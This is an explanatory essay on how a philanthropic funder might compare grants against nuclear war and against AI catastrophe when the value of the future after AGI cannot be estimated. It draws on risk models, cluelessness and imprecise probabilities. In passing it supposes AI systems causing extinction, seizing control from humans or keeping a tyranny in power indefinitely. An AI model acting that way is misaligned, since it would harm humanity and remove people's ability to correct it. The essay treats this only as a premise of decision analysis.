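# How to weigh other risks when outcomes after AGI are too uncertain to estimate

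## The question and the terms it needs

Some charitable funders try to prevent catastrophes that could end human civilisation or permanently damage it. Suppose one of them has $20 million and is choosing between two proposals. The first would lower the chance of a nuclear war, for instance by paying for better crisis communication between nuclear-armed states. The second would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, in which the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and the funder expects it within a decade or two.

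A nuclear war would be terrible for people alive today, and that is reason enough to want to prevent one. But the usual case for ranking nuclear war among the world's most important problems also rests on the possibility that a bad enough war would be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The loss would then include everything later generations would have had, and there could be a great many of them. If humanity lasted another million years at its present size, the next fifteen years would hold 0.0015% of all the life still to come. On the funder's timeline, the rest would come after AGI.

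So nearly everything the nuclear grant might protect lies in a period that nobody can predict. People might flourish, a small group might use AI to rule everyone else indefinitely, or there might be no people at all, only machines whose inner lives (if they have any) are a mystery. Both grants depend on this period, but the nuclear grant helps humanity reach it, while the AI grant is meant to change how it goes.

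Professional grantmakers worry about this problem. In *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?*, Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025) asked readers of an effective altruism forum what they would want to know first if they had $20 million to give away. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. One reader wanted to know whether the lives of future beings will be good or bad on average, and remarked that the answer "weighs over all existential risk cause areas". The reader is right, because if life after AGI would be bad on the whole, a grant that makes sure it happens could do harm.

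An *earlier risk* is the chance that a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, happens before AGI arrives. *Post-AGI value* is the total value, good minus bad, of everything that happens after AGI arrives.

### How soon AGI might arrive

"A decade or two" is a cautious guess by the standards of late 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. His estimate has shortened all year. In April he called AGI within five years very likely, and in June he estimated three to five years, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

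The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more detailed forecast on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, automated researchers that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. For this forecast, they assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

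The forecast also relies heavily on one piece of evidence. The evaluation group METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Because the forecast changed so much in such a short time, it could presumably change back.

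Another view is that AGI is already here. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra itself meets the definition. Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. For the funder, the important point is when AI changes the world so much that ordinary expectations about the future stop being useful, and that may come well after someone first claims to have reached AGI.

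Slower forecasts exist, but they date from earlier in the year. Of these, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, defines AGI most carefully. It counts a system as AGI only if the system is on sale, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Readers often quote the 2050 figure without that condition. Combining the two figures gives a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events,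 gave a median of 2047 on the same condition.

Forecasts on the site Metaculus were between these extremes in February 2026, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier, though the median was still much closer than in 2020, when it was 50 years away.

The recent forecasting record favours the shorter AGI timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress and found that nearly all of them had expected too little. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Nobody has shown that the same correction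 holds over longer spans, but if it did, Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years would become two to nine, which is still within the funder's first decade.

The date of AGI matters because a later date leaves more time for another catastrophe to happen first. For illustration, if the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of one before AGI would be about 3% with AGI three years away and about 18% with AGI twenty years away.

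### Expected value and deep uncertainty

The standard way to compare two risky options is by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. To use invented numbers, if the nuclear grant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a war that would kill a billion people, and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected value is 0.001 × 1 billion + 0.999 × 0, or one million deaths averted, at a cost of $20 each. The figure of one million measures how good a bet the grant is, even though the grant will almost certainly avert no deaths.

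The 1 in 1,000 is a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Nobody can calculate it from the frequency of past nuclear wars, because there have been too few. A credence can rest on good evidence or on hardly any, and you can't tell which from the number alone.

This becomes a serious matter when the evidence runs out. *Deep uncertainty* is a state in which nobody can justify any single model or probability distribution for the outcomes. The term has a fuller definition in Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term planning for the research institute RAND. On their account, uncertainty is deep when analysts lack, or the people making a decision dispute, at least one of the following:

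1. the right conceptual model of how the main forces shaping the future relate to one another;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in that model;
3. a way of valuing the different outcomes.

We seem to lack the models, probabilities and shared values needed to evaluate outcomes after AGI. There is no accepted model of how an economy or a government works once machines can do nearly all the thinking. Even with a model, somebody would have to estimate quantities such as the chance that people keep control of the machines, and no past case supplies that number. People would also disagree about whether an outcome was good even if they knew every detail of it, for example that there would be a trillion digital minds and few humans. Lempert and colleagues tested their methods on sustainable development, where they could at least build scenarios out of growth rates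 and population figures. They recommended looking for a *robust* strategy, which does reasonably well against the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, instead of the best strategy for a single best guess.

Better forecasting might help. Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear whether their skill carries over to less ordinary questions, such as the conditional forecasts Alexander singles out, which estimate how likely one thing is if another happens. The funder's question is conditional: if there is no nuclear war and AGI arrives, how good will the world be? It is also harder than most conditional questions, because no judge will ever be able to score the answer.

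### Three claims about the unknown future

"Nobody knows what happens after AGI" can mean at least three different things, and arguments about earlier risks often slide from one to another.

"Too uncertain to estimate" may mean only that post-AGI value is unknown but has an expected value. Suppose the future after AGI will be worth either +100 or −50 units of value, and the funder has good grounds for a credence of 60% in the better outcome. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. The funder doesn't know which future will come but can still use 40 in the calculation. Insurers routinely make decisions under this kind of uncertainty.

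A much stronger claim is that post-AGI value has no *justified* expected value. Perhaps the evidence fits a credence of 30% just as well as one of 60%. At 30% the sum is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, so a future that looked worth protecting now looks slightly worse than nothing. If the funder has no reason to prefer one credence to the other, then neither 40 nor −5 is the right number to use, and it is far from obvious that averaging them is any better. Some philosophers would represent the funder's state of mind with a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

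A third possible meaning is that post-AGI value may be known to be extreme, either very good or very bad. This is a claim about size, and it is compatible with either of the other two. Suppose the possible outcomes are worth +1,000,000 and −1,000,000. A 51% credence in the good outcome gives an expected value of +20,000, and a 49% credence gives −20,000. A funder who can defend the 51% has a very strong reason to get humanity safely to AGI. A funder who cannot tell 51% from 49% is worse off than before, because a difference too small to argue about now determines whether survival is good or bad in expectation. Extreme stakes therefore make missing probabilities matter more, though they are sometimes presented as making up for them.

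### Outweighing and undercutting

There are also two quite different ways in which AGI could make the nuclear grant look like a poor choice.

One is *outweighing*, which makes another cause less important by comparison without reducing that cause's value. Suppose the funder learns that the AI grant would avert five million deaths in expectation. The nuclear grant would still avert one million, but it would now rank second.

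*Undercutting* reduces the value of the work on the other cause itself. A funder might pay for a vaccine factory that will open in 2045 as a defence against pandemics. If AI systems can design and make vaccines faster and more cheaply from 2035, the factory will add little, however few other good projects there are. (Whether AGI would solve problems of this kind is a separate dispute.) Doubt about the value of the future after AGI can also undercut other work. If much of the reason for preventing a nuclear war was the long future after AGI, and that future turns out to be worth nothing, the nuclear grant loses much of its value, although it still saves the people the war would have killed.

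The difference between being outweighed and being undercut matters for funding. A cause that AI work outweighs gets funded once the best AI projects have all the money they can use, but a project that AGI has undercut may not deserve funding even then. The two claims also need different evidence. Showing that AI work outweighs nuclear work requires comparing them, while showing that AGI undercuts a nuclear project requires only an explanation of what AGI does to that project.

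### The possible answers

The funder might conclude that earlier risks count for less than they used to, because much of the case for preventing them rested on a future that nobody can now estimate, or because AGI outweighs or undercuts them. The funder might also conclude that they count for as much as before. One reason is that the future still has a positive expected value, even if the estimate is rough. Another is that ignorance about life after AGI weakens the case for the AI grant to the same degree, so it doesn't change the ranking.

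Or earlier risks might matter most. A nuclear war in 2030 would kill people whose lives and deaths are easy enough to understand, and the harm to them does not depend on anything that happens after AGI. If those are the only stakes the funder can still judge, it may be right to allocate the $20 million based on them.

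## How the value of preventing an earlier catastrophe depends on what follows AGI

To compare the nuclear grant with the AI grant, the funder needs a calculation that includes both risks. The simplest one splits the future into two stages, before AGI and after it, and needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that an earlier catastrophe strikes before AGI arrives;
- q, the chance of an AI catastrophe, given that humanity gets as far as AGI;
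- N, the value that an earlier catastrophe would destroy directly, mainly the remaining lives of people alive now;
- W, the value of everything after AGI if the transition goes well;
- X, the value of everything after AGI if it goes badly.

X is zero if AI kills everyone and leaves nothing of value behind. It could be positive if the machines that replace us have lives worth living, or negative if the outcome contains a lot of suffering.

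The expected post-AGI value, F, is the average of W and X, weighted by their chances:

F = (1 − q)W + qX

Assume for now that an earlier catastrophe would end everything. Then humanity gets N and F only by avoiding one, which has a chance of 1 − p, so the expected value of the whole future is

(1 − p)(N + F)

If the nuclear grant cuts p by a small amount d, the chance of avoiding an earlier catastrophe rises by d, and the gain is d(N + F). If the AI grant cuts q by d, it shifts that much probability from the bad outcome to the good one, which raises F by d(W − X). That only helps if humanity reaches AGI, so the gain is d(1 − p)(W − X).

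As an invented example, let p be 0.02, q 0.2, N 1, W 1,000 and X 0, so that F is 800. Lowering p by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 801 = 8.01, and lowering q by one point is worth 0.01 × 0.98 × 1,000 = 9.8, so the two grants are close in value. If the funder becomes much more pessimistic about AI and raises q to 0.9, F falls to 100. Lowering p by a point is then worth only 1.01, while lowering q by a point is still worth 9.8.

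So a high AI risk lowers the value of preventing earlier catastrophes. Someone who is nearly sure that AI will kill everyone has little reason to get humanity safely to AGI, apart from the value of the years before AGI. The table adds other values of X.

| q | X | F | One point off p | One point off q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 800 | 8.01 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 100 | 1.01 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 900 | 9.01 | 4.9 |
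| 0.2 | −1,000 | 600 | 6.01 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | −4,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 49 |

The nuclear grant is better if the future after an AI catastrophe would still be half as good as the best case. If that future would be terrible, the AI grant is much better, because it prevents something worse than extinction.

These values are per percentage point, and lowering one risk by a point may cost far more than lowering the other by a point. With q at 0.2 and X at 0, the nuclear grant is the better choice if $20 million takes about 1.23 times as many points off p as it would off q. With q at 0.9, it would have to take off 9.7 times as many. A funder who cannot choose between q = 0.2 and q = 0.9, but can defend giving them equal credence, can use the average, 0.55. F is then 450, and a point off p is worth 4.51.

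A nuclear war might also leave survivors who rebuild and eventually reach AGI. If only a share s of earlier catastrophes would end humanity's future, and survivors of the rest would get the same F, reducing p by d is worth d(N + sF). If s is 1 in 100, the value of reducing p by one percentage point drops from 8.01 to 0.09. This correction is larger than the one for AI pessimism, and it applies to nuclear war however AGI turns out.

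### Surviving every risk

When X is zero and N is small enough to ignore, the expected value becomes (1 − p)(1 − q)W, the product of two chances of survival and W. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out how to divide a budget among several independent risks when the only goal is to survive them all. For each risk, they divide the current chance of surviving it by the amount a dollar would add to that chance. The lower the result, the more money the risk should get.

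So, other things being equal, the deadlier risk deserves more effort. In their example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

Few people seem to find this intuitive. Elga and colleagues asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. The participants responded to how much good the money would do against each risk, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

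If q is 90%, the funder is in a similar position, because humanity has a 10% chance of surviving AGI. Raising that chance by one percentage point improves humanity's prospects by a tenth, while raising the chance of avoiding nuclear war from 98% to 99% improves them by about a hundredth. This difference nearly disappears when both risks are small. If p were 2% and q were 3%, reducing p by one percentage point would be worth 0.97% of W, and reducing q by one point would be worth 0.98%.

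### If the danger never ends

The numbers so far rely on W being 1,000 times N, which requires a good transition to lead to a very long or very rich future. That depends on the risks that remain afterwards. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that people who think existential risk is high usually overestimate the value of reducing it, because they forget that the same risk would shorten the future they are trying to save.

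Thorstad begins with a Simple Model that comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

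Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, for instance, brings it down to 18%. Thorstad shows that the cut is worth exactly fv, which in this case is a tenth of the value of one century. The starting risk makes no difference, so halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than the value of one century.

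The two-stage formula gives the same answer. N is now the value of this century, v, and F is the value of all later centuries, v(1 − r)/r, so together they equal v/r. The cut in risk, d, is fr, and multiplying it by v/r gives fv. When r is higher, cutting it by the fraction f removes more risk, but the expected future is also shorter, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

The result is worse for the pessimist when cuts in risk are measured in percentage points. A cut of d is now worth dv/r, so cutting a risk of 0.2% by 0.1 percentage points is worth a hundred times as much as cutting a risk of 20% by the same amount.

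Later centuries may be better than this one. Thorstad considers a model in which value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first. If the risk is 20% in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century. If the risk is 0.2%, the same proportional cut is worth nearly 50,000 times that value. Cutting the risk in every future century also adds little value when the risk is high. In the Simple Model, permanently reducing a 20% risk by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century.

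What does restore very large values is the *time of perils*, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. Suppose the dangerous period lasts n centuries at risk r, and the safe future after it is worth S. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ⁿ] + fr(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹S

The first part is never more than one century, so any huge value has to come from the second. That requires a large S, which is possible only if risk is very low after the dangerous centuries end. It also requires a small n, because each dangerous century lowers the chance of ever reaching safety. The next table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth.

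| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(A sentence in the penultimate draft gives 160 for the case of two centuries and 0.1%, but Thorstad's formula and table both give 16.)

Thorstad doubts three arguments for the time of perils but explicitly sets aside a fourth, that advanced AI would end it, which is the one the funder cares about. If N stands for one century of life as it is now, then W = 1,000 is almost exactly what the Simple Model gives for a risk of 0.1% a century after AGI. If the risk after a good transition were still 20% a century, W would be 4. With q at 0.2, cutting p by one percentage point would then be worth 0.042, and cutting q by one point would be worth 0.039. Both grants would lose more than 99% of their value, and the nuclear grant would become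 worth slightly more than the other, because the people alive now would make up a quarter of what it protects.

### Background risk

*Background risk* is the chance that something else destroys the future that an intervention has protected. For example, a grant that prevents a nuclear war leaves other risks that might kill everyone later. In the two-stage model, q is a background risk for the nuclear grant and p is one for the AI grant. If X is zero, a q of 0.2 reduces the post-AGI value that the nuclear grant would otherwise protect by 20%, while a p of 0.02 reduces the value of the AI grant by only 2%.

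*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) shows how much this can matter in practice by reworking a well-known 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, and assumed that without such a catastrophe, Earth would have a population of 10 billion for another million years. One of their three ways of estimating the biological risk put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved, which is very cheap.

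Thorstad adds the other existential risks to this calculation. If the total risk is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 per year of life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had also assumed that the programme would reduce the risk in every future century. If it reduces the risk only in this century, the range becomes $35,000 to $100,000. For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

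But if the total risk is only 1% a century, the cost goes back to $18 to $50, provided the programme still works in every century. Someone who is optimistic about background risk can therefore accept Thorstad's correction and keep the original conclusion. The correction is a problem for pessimists, and Thorstad points out that many people in this debate may have been "arguing on behalf of their opponents". For example, claiming that AI will probably kill everyone weakens the case for funding pandemic prevention.

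The same warning is not a bad argument for the AI grant. In the two-stage model, reducing q by one percentage point is worth 9.8 whether q is 0.2 or 0.9, because humanity faces q only once and receives W if it gets through. In the Simple Model, a higher risk makes a one-point reduction less valuable, because a high risk this century means an equally high risk in every later century. AI pessimists can consistently hold that AI risk is very high and that reducing it is extremely valuable if they expect a safe world after a good transition, but not if they expect an equal danger every century.

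### Counting in years

Modelling risk by the century is awkward for a funder who expects AGI in ten years. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, rebuilds the model so that each year has its own risk and its own value. Each year's value is multiplied by the probability that humanity survives to that year. The value of an intervention is the total across all years with the lowered risks, minus the total with the original risks.

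This makes it possible to study what Muñoz Morán calls *persistence*, which is how long an intervention keeps the risk down. A law might last five years before a new government repeals it, while an asteroid shield might work for thousands of years.

In the worked example, the risk of extinction is 0.2229% a year for a century and 0.01% a year after that, and the calculation stops after 10,000 years. The higher rate gives about a one in five chance of extinction by the end of the century. (The main text mistakenly calls this a one in five chance of *surviving*, but a footnote states it correctly.) An intervention that halves the risk for five years raises the value of the future from 5,116.5 to 5,145.2 years of the present world, a gain of about 28.6 years.

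We can check this with the two-stage formula. Halving the risk for five years raises the chance of surviving them by about 0.554 percentage points, and the period after that is worth about 5,170 years to anyone who reaches it. Multiplying the two gives 28.6 years. The stopping point also matters, because the intervention would be worth about 45 years if the same risks continued for ever.

Muñoz Morán compares 20 scenarios, combining four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth in value. The risk might stay constant, fall steadily, follow the time of perils, or include two "great filters", which are periods of unusually high risk with safer periods after them. The time of perils is the special case with only one filter. The two-filter pattern is relevant to AGI because humanity might survive AGI and then face some other danger that nobody has thought of yet. With the report's default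 settings, a second filter makes a five-year intervention only about a fifth less valuable.

The growth of value makes far more difference. With constant risk and constant value, an intervention that reduces the risk by one part in 10,000 for five years is worth about 0.0005 years, or roughly four and a half hours, of the present world. In the time of perils with constant value, it is worth about 18 times as much. But if value also grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in all directions, the same intervention is worth about 55,000 years, some six million times as much as in the time of perils without growth. So the claim that preventing a nuclear war is astronomically valuable depends mostly on how rich, large or happy civilisation will become, and much less on nuclear war itself.

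An intervention is worth more the longer it lasts, but with diminishing returns. In the time of perils scenario with constant value, an intervention that lasts 50 years is worth ten times as much as one that lasts five, but going from 50 years to 500 only multiplies the value by 2.3, since most of the extra years fall after the danger has passed. Muñoz Morán doubts that many interventions last longer than 50 years, because political or technological changes tend to weaken them and somebody else might have done the same thing a little later. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of the work, concludes that vast values appear only in certain scenarios, each of which requires many assumptions.

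### Catastrophes that leave people poorer

Unlike Thorstad's models, in which catastrophes leave no survivors, *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) considers catastrophes that people survive but that permanently reduce their consumption. Its main result is that a society facing several such catastrophes cannot evaluate each one separately, because preventing all of them may be a mistake even if preventing any one of them alone would be worth the cost.

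Martin and Pindyck illustrate this with two catastrophes that are certain to happen at a later date unless society acts to avert them, and that would each halve consumption. Extra consumption matters more to people the poorer they are, which Martin and Pindyck represent by setting a standard measure, relative risk aversion, at 2. If there were only one catastrophe, society would be willing to give up 33% of its consumption, now and later, to avert it. If the other catastrophe were still going to happen, society would give up 40% to avert the first. But it would give up 60% to avert both, less than the 80% it would reach by adding 40% for each.

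Now suppose that averting either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Since 35 is less than 40, each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. The utility function gives negative numbers, and higher is better. Welfare is −5 if society averts neither catastrophe, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both, so it should avert only one. Paying 35% to avert the first makes people poorer, and paying another 35% would then hurt them more than averting the second would help.

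Tackling the most urgent problem first and then working down the list can miss the best plan. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. If society can avert only one, the first is the best choice. Averting all three is better still, but the best plan is to avert only the second and third.

A $20 million grant is much too small to make the world noticeably poorer, so the funder can ignore this problem with costs, although governments and anyone adding up a long list of worthwhile projects cannot. But background risk does matter to the funder, and Martin and Pindyck find that it has the opposite effect to the one Thorstad describes. A second catastrophe raises the value of averting the first, as long as relative risk aversion is above 1, because people who will suffer one disaster will be poorer, and sparing them another is worth more.

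The value of preventing a nuclear war depends on what kind of AI catastrophe might follow. If AI would cause human extinction, preventing the war is less valuable because fewer people will live to benefit. If AI would instead cause a long economic collapse that billions of people survive, preventing the war could be more valuable. A funder who has only a general sense that AI will "go badly" therefore doesn't yet know whether this makes a grant to prevent nuclear war more or less valuable.

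### What the models assume about F

Each of these calculations requires an assumption about the value of the future. Elga and colleagues treat survival as the goal, whatever comes after it. *High risk, low reward* assumes that each century is worth at least as much as the present one for as long as humanity lasts. Muñoz Morán models several ways value could grow but leaves futures with negative value for later research. Martin and Pindyck don't assign a separate value to the world after AGI. In their main model, consumption grows at a steady rate, and catastrophes that occur at known average rates reduce it.

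Thorstad and Muñoz Morán also count only extinction as a catastrophe. Their calculations leave out futures in which humanity survives under a permanent dictatorship or shares the world with billions of suffering machines. The two-stage model can include such futures through X, but somebody still has to choose its value. If q is 0.2 and W is 1,000, an X of −4,005 makes N + F zero, so preventing an earlier catastrophe is worth nothing, and any lower X makes preventing it harmful. The indeterminacy argument concerns whether anyone can say if X is above or below that value. A funder who cannot estimate F can still be confident in N, but N contributes only 0.01 of the 8.01 in the original example.

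## The argument that post-AGI value is indeterminate

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can justify a number for F, the expected post-AGI value, or even say whether it is positive. If they are right, the comparison between the nuclear grant and leaving the $20 million in the bank may be *indeterminate*, meaning that neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

The argument has seven steps:

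1. From an impartial point of view, which counts everyone's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live, one act is better than another if its total consequences are better in expectation.
2. Nearly all the value at stake in avoiding an earlier catastrophe comes after AGI.
3. There are serious reasons to expect life after AGI to be very good and serious reasons to expect it to be very bad, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. There are probably more reasons that nobody has thought of.
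4. Someone in this position should not have a single credence about post-AGI value. A set of probabilities fits the evidence better.
5. On some probabilities in the set, getting humanity safely to AGI has a positive expected value. On others the value is negative, even after counting the people an earlier catastrophe would have killed.
6. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set.
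7. So preventing an earlier catastrophe is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, nor exactly as good.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves introduced the idea of reasons that resist weighing and suggested using a set of probabilities. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Mogensen added the rule in step 6 and drew the sceptical conclusion. Both were writing mainly about ordinary charities. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni made the point about reasons nobody has thought of and applied it to AI.

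### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Cluelessness* means having no justified view on whether an act's total consequences are better than those of its alternative. Greaves thinks one kind of cluelessness is harmless and another may not be.

Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. You delay her, yourself and some other people by a few seconds, and they delay others. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly means a different sperm and a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of your stopping, and together these effects matter far more than the lady's safe crossing.

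The good and bad effects probably don't cancel out. If you take 10,000 one-metre steps, each forwards or backwards at random, you will end up about 80 metres from where you started on average, and the distance tends to grow with more steps. So you have almost no idea whether helping the old lady will make the world better.

Greaves replies that you can still compare expected values. Helping the old lady cross might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might walking past, and every story in which helping does so is matched by an equally plausible one in which walking past does. In cases like this, known as *simple cluelessness*, the stories cancel out, and the difference in expected value comes from the old lady's safe crossing. The nuclear grant will also change which children people conceive, and the funder can ignore that for the same reason.

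*Complex cluelessness* arises when you have reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better than another's, reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to protect people from malaria. Charity evaluators recommend it mainly because it saves young children. But those children may later have children of their own, while parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. The population could rise or fall, and there are respectable arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These effects might well outweigh the benefit to the children saved.

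The case that the world has too many people rests on different facts from the case that it has too few, so no symmetry here justifies a credence of exactly 50% in each. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

Greaves herself is tentative. She points out that choosing a career or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and that most people make these decisions without much distress. So either people worry too much about charity, or complex cluelessness is not the real source of their worry.

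### Sets of probabilities

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow, but you don't know how many are of each color. Your credence in drawing a red ball should be 1/3, but any probability from 0 to 2/3 of drawing a black ball is compatible with what you know.

An *imprecise credence* is a degree of belief represented by a set of probabilities, none of which is favored over the others. Your imprecise credence in black might be the whole range from 0 to 2/3. Your *representor* is the set of probability functions that represents all your imprecise credences. Here, each function corresponds to one possible mixture of black and yellow balls.

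You can now choose between three bets, each paying $100 if you draw the right colour. A bet on red has an expected value of $33.33 on every function in the representor. A bet on black has an expected value between $0 and $66.67, depending on the function. A bet on black or yellow has an expected value of $66.67 on every function.

*Maximality* is the rule that one option is preferred to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability function in the representor. By this rule, the bet on "black or yellow" is better than the bet on red. But neither red nor black is better than the other, because red has the higher expected value on some functions and black has it on others. They aren't equally good either. If they were, raising the prize for red to $101 would make red the better bet, but black would still have the higher expected value on many functions.

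For an urn, it is reasonable to say, as many people would, that your credence in black should be 1/3, since you have no more reason to expect black than yellow. This reasoning is much weaker in cases of complex cluelessness, which are complex because the possibilities lack that symmetry.

Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out maximality. The main alternatives also have problems. One requires you to rank options by their lowest expected value on any function in the representor. Mogensen thinks rationality may allow such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. Greaves objects that if maximality permits both options, choosing between them should feel no worse than choosing between two identical items, and she thinks real cluelessness feels much worse.

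Mogensen compares the bed-net charity with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children, at about $7,500 a wish. Both have unknown effects on the chance of human extinction, and a change in that chance of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could matter more than everything else the charities do. If the evidence doesn't show which charity has the better effect on extinction risk, someone who accepts imprecise credences and maximality need not prefer the one that saves lives.

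Mogensen expects much the same of work to prevent extinction, since nobody has good evidence that it improves the distant future. Mogensen is still inclined to believe that the usual rankings of causes are right, but says they lack a satisfactory theory to support them.

### Why the future could be bad

The funder is mainly uncertain about whether success would be good, rather than whether a grant would work. There are reasons for optimism, which Kruus (2025) grants for the sake of argument in *Axiological Cluelessness*. People live longer than they used to, far fewer children die, and many societies have extended moral concern to groups they once excluded. If these trends continued for a million years, post-AGI value would be enormous and positive.

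Digital minds are one reason to hesitate before estimating the value of post-AGI outcomes. They might eventually far outnumber biological humans, so their welfare could account for most of that value. But it may be hard to tell whether a given AI system can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences and, if it can, whether its life is good or bad. An economy run on a trillion minds that enjoy their work might look the same to a visitor as one run on a trillion minds that suffer.

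Animals raise a similar problem, though we have some evidence about how they live now. Kruus reports that most researchers who study wild animal welfare think wild animals' lives probably contain more suffering than happiness, and that many philosophers say the same of farmed animals. People who settled other planets might take farms with them or create whole ecosystems, and a future that was wonderful for humans could then be bad on balance. But people might instead come to prefer other food and leave the other planets bare, in which case there could be no farms and very few wild animals.

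Even for humans, the trend could reverse. DiGiovanni considers futures in which relatively malevolent people make their values permanent and then spread through space. Tyrants have died and their enemies have overthrown their regimes, but AI systems that never age or disobey might keep a regime in power indefinitely. Natural selection has also often favoured fear and pain, which Kruus mentions as a reason to doubt that human biology guarantees a life worth living.

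These reasons are hard to combine into a credence because they are so different from one another. The fall in child mortality is almost no evidence about whether a machine can suffer, and a theory of consciousness wouldn't help us estimate the chance of a permanent dictatorship. Greaves describes the same situation on a much smaller scale.

### What aliens would do with the same resources

So far, the comparison has been between a human future and nothing at all. But if humanity dies out before it can settle space, other civilisations might eventually use the resources it would have reached. According to the *Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, the universe would therefore lose little value from humanity's extinction.

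The hypothesis is that if humanity never settled space, other civilisations would take most of the resources we would have used, and would create about as much value from each unit of them as we would. Its proponents' best guess is that these civilisations would take at least 84% of the resources, and they put the value created per unit at 90% of ours. Multiplying the two gives about 75%, so they describe the hypothesis as 75% correct. They mean that a universe in which humanity never settles space would still be worth 75% as much as one in which it does, not that the hypothesis has a 75% chance of being true. Preventing human extinction would therefore be worth 75% less over the long run than people usually think.

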